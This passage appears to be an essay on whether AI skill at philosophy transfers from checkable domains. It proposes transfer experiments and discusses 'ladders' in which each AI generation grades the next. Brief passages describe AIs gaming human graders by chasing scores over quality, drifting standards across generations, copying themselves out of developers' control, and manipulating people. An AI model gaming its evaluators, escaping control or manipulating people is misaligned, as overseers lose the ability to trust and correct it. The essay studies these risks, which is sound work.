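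In 2023, someone asked Dai whether people who are good at science and people who are good at philosophy really differ. Dai replied that cryptographers must be highly intelligent and careful, but that most did not seem to be particularly good philosophers. This is weak evidence, because most cryptographers have never tried to do much philosophy. Dai counted a lack of interest in philosophy as a philosophical mistake, but that assumes a view about what good philosophy involves. A fairer comparison would give cryptographers and equally able people from other fields the same philosophical training and have judges rate their work without knowing who wrote it.

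Williamson also faces a historical objection. *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a paper from January 2026, observes that philosophers have adopted a scientific model of inquiry and publish far more than they used to, but still don't converge on the big questions. Williamson can point to other kinds of progress, and has said that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. Chalmers agrees, but thinks the new knowledge mostly concerns smaller questions, such as which definitions fail and what follows from what. Scientists' knowledge also consists largely of answers to small questions, but together those answers have often resolved big ones.

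### Mathematics and open-ended research

AI results from 2026 offer some evidence about transfer. In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

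That same month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick to their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with verifiable answers and what it achieves on open-ended ones.

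Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but differed by 17 percentage points on its real tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored below Claude Opus 5 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index despite doing better on many general benchmarks. So success on checkable questions doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, and sometimes the model that does better on checkable questions does worse on others.

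This is a problem for Shulman's plan, but it doesn't clearly favour Dai over Williamson. Epoch AI's research is mostly empirical, so its staff were not asking the models to do philosophy. The same weaknesses would hurt a philosopher, and would explain why the definitions in the Counterexample Game grew longer without getting better. The important division may be between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement, which includes much of science as well as philosophy. Developers have also had far more practice at training models on problems with checkable answers. The gap may shrink once they learn to train models on problems that need judgement. Forethought's interview with Dai covered whether philosophical competence must lag behind mathematics, science and coding at all.

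### An experiment on transfer

Williamson's view leads to a prediction that people could test. If philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, then ways of reasoning that help with forecasting should help with philosophy about as much as they help with mathematics. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Write 100 sets of instructions for reasoning, all of them sensible, that vary in the ways Shulman's plan describes. Give each set to a copy of the same language model, so that differences in knowledge can't affect the results.
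2. Score every copy on unpublished mathematical problems, forecasts of coming events, and the results of experiments that haven't appeared yet.
3. Have every copy also write objections to philosophical positions. Philosophers from several traditions then rate the objections without knowing which instructions produced them.
4. Calculate how closely each pair of scores correlates across the 100 copies.

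If the scores for mathematics, forecasting and experiments correlate with one another at about 0.5, Williamson's view predicts that scores for philosophy will correlate with them about as strongly. A correlation near zero would support Dai's suspicion, and selecting methods as Shulman proposes would then be little better than selecting them at random.

The team would have to allow for noisy ratings. In the standard formula, the correlation that researchers observe is

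true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

If the true correlation were 0.6, and the reliability were 0.8 for the checkable questions and 0.5 for the philosophers' ratings, the team would see a correlation of only about 0.38. They would notice the effect with 100 copies, because chance alone rarely produces a correlation above 0.2 in a sample that size, but chance could easily hide it with 20.

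The instructions might also have little effect on how the model reasons. All the correlations would then be low, including those between the sciences, and the experiment would provide no evidence about philosophy. The team should therefore agree beforehand to draw no conclusion unless the scores on checkable questions correlate with one another.

Step 3 relies on raters, so a positive result might mean only that successful forecasters write in a style philosophers like. The team could add questions that began as philosophy and now have definite answers, such as whether a theory of Gödel's positive properties must imply that everything true is necessary. The answers would have to be new results that the model hasn't read about. The questions would also be unrepresentative, because philosophical questions tend to move into other fields once people find a reliable way to answer them. Chalmers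 calls this "disciplinary speciation". A method that does well on these questions could therefore still do badly on the ones that remain in philosophy.

### Letting each generation judge the next

Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen have argued that people may not be intelligent enough to answer the big questions of philosophy. Van Inwagen thought it unlikely that the necessary level of intelligence would happen to be just within human reach. Chalmers replied at the end of his paper that science and mathematics seem to be just within reach, so philosophy might be as well. If it isn't, he suggested, people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, which could build more intelligent ones, and some later generation might find the answers.

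Someone would have to check that each generation of AIs was better at philosophy than the last. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade the reasoning of AIs, developers use the grades to improve them, and each improved generation then grades the next. The judges would assess how well an AI reasons, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions, though a sufficiently absurd conclusion would still suggest that something had gone wrong. Developers could run several ladders at once and see whether the resulting AIs reached the same views.

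The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Hardly anyone had thought of a case like Gettier's, but most epistemologists saw its force after reading his three-page paper. A counterexample is unusual, however, because it comes with most of the evidence a reader needs to judge it. To judge whether a new definition of knowledge is correct, readers have to look for counterexamples themselves, which is as hard as much of the original work. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate, but checking that an opening move is the best one takes about as much searching as finding it. People may therefore be much better at judging objections than at producing them, but have little such advantage with theories.

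In a simple model, s is a generation's skill at philosophy, and g is how far above its own level it can still judge reliably. Training can raise the next generation to s + g. If s starts at 100 and g stays at 10, skill rises by 10 each generation without limit. If g starts at 10 and halves with every generation, skill goes from 100 to 110, 115 and 117.5, and never reaches 120. Bentham's Bulldog would find it surprising if the judges' advantage suddenly disappeared, but a gradual decline like this one would be enough to keep skill below a fixed limit.

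If the judges' grades stopped tracking the quality of the reasoning, people might not notice. Developers would keep choosing the AIs with the highest grades, but they would now be selecting for whatever impressed the judges. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith recommends methods of this general kind for training AIs. Dai objected in a comment that human evaluations don't seem safe when something far more capable is searching for ways to score well on them.

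Small changes in standards could also add up. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.95 with those the previous generation would have given, and the deviations are independent. After 20 generations, the correlation with the original philosophers' grades would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Some of the change might be improvement, but the philosophers could no longer tell how much.

Current models are not promising judges. Epoch AI found that they preferred their own output to better work by people, and in the Counterexample Game, Opus accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the human raters did. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan needs. The podcast also discussed the opposite danger, that judges would reject conclusions merely because they seem weird and so entrench a mediocre morality.

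Researchers could test how many generations a ladder stays reliable by building one in mathematics. The AIs would write proofs in ordinary prose, and each generation would grade the next without using a proof checker. The researchers would secretly translate the proofs into Lean to check them, and record when the grades stopped tracking which proofs were correct. An early failure would be strong evidence against using a ladder for philosophy, but success would be less informative because a proof, like a counterexample, comes with the evidence for it.

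### If good philosophy is partly human

These tests were mostly designed to find methods that lead to the truth. But Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, allows that some philosophical questions may have no single correct answer. He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether ordinary morality permits medical experiments on pigs. Several ways of extending a concept may be equally legitimate, and people may still care a great deal about which one an AI follows.

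Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He doesn't rule out that such philosophy is also correct in some absolute sense. But if ethics depends partly on contingent facts about people, teaching it to an AI may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

In that case, held-out human judgements would be closer to what matters, as long as they came from people who had reflected properly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral questions would even become easier for AIs if the answers depended on human attitudes, because one could verify what people would care about in given circumstances. But one could verify this only after somebody had specified the circumstances. The philosophers who considered the footbridge case first gave different answers from those who considered it second,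 though both groups had reflected a little.

Agreement between models would also need a different interpretation. If they agree because they all learned from human writing, that may be part of what Carlsmith wants, although they could have learned common opinions without learning how people would revise them. Shulman's plan looks worse, because mathematics and forecasting reward habits that any successful reasoner would need. Carlsmith suspects that aliens might assess the safety of a new technology much as people do, but he is less sure that they would do ethics the same way. An AI could answer checkable questions very well and still extend moral concepts in a direction that almost no human would accept. A ladder of judges would carry a similar risk, since there might be no independent truth against which to correct later generations if they drifted.

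All these tests mainly measure what an AI can do. Carlsmith expects very advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy, since they will be able to work out how people would reason. He worries more about whether they will reason that way when they act. A model could predict every answer in the next PhilPapers survey and still base its decisions on something else, so researchers would have to study its conduct as well as its answers.

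People also disagree about how to do philosophy. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whose goals it should serve, and leaves both open. Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, thought people would have to impose one tradition on everybody, reproduce the range of traditions in AIs, or find a compromise, and considered none of these acceptable.

Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has to settle the right method now. A good future probably requires good answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but people can take the next few steps well without knowing all the later ones. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise the worst things an AI might do, such as killing everyone or copying itself out of its developers' control. So he would first build AIs that follow instructions and can be trusted not to do such things, then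 use them to help with the harder questions. He adds that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and usually have the chance to correct themselves later.

Dai replied that AIs might become better than people at most things while remaining bad at philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop. Dai later saw one narrow way to avoid this, which was for the AIs themselves to realise how bad they are at philosophy and what that implies, but didn't expect this to happen by default. The disagreement is largely about how many irreversible decisions will come early, and philosophical tests can't settle that.

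Carlsmith accepts that AIs that help with research will need a sound idea of what counts as manipulation from the start, because they will talk to people constantly and may be very good at predicting how they will respond. Often an AI can't settle the matter by asking, because it may know that one accurate description of its behaviour will lead a person to call it manipulative and that another, equally accurate, will lead the same person to approve. Researchers who test an AI's grasp of manipulation would therefore have to collect human verdicts under several descriptions of each case. If the verdicts differ, the researchers would have to decide which one to count before they could score the AI.
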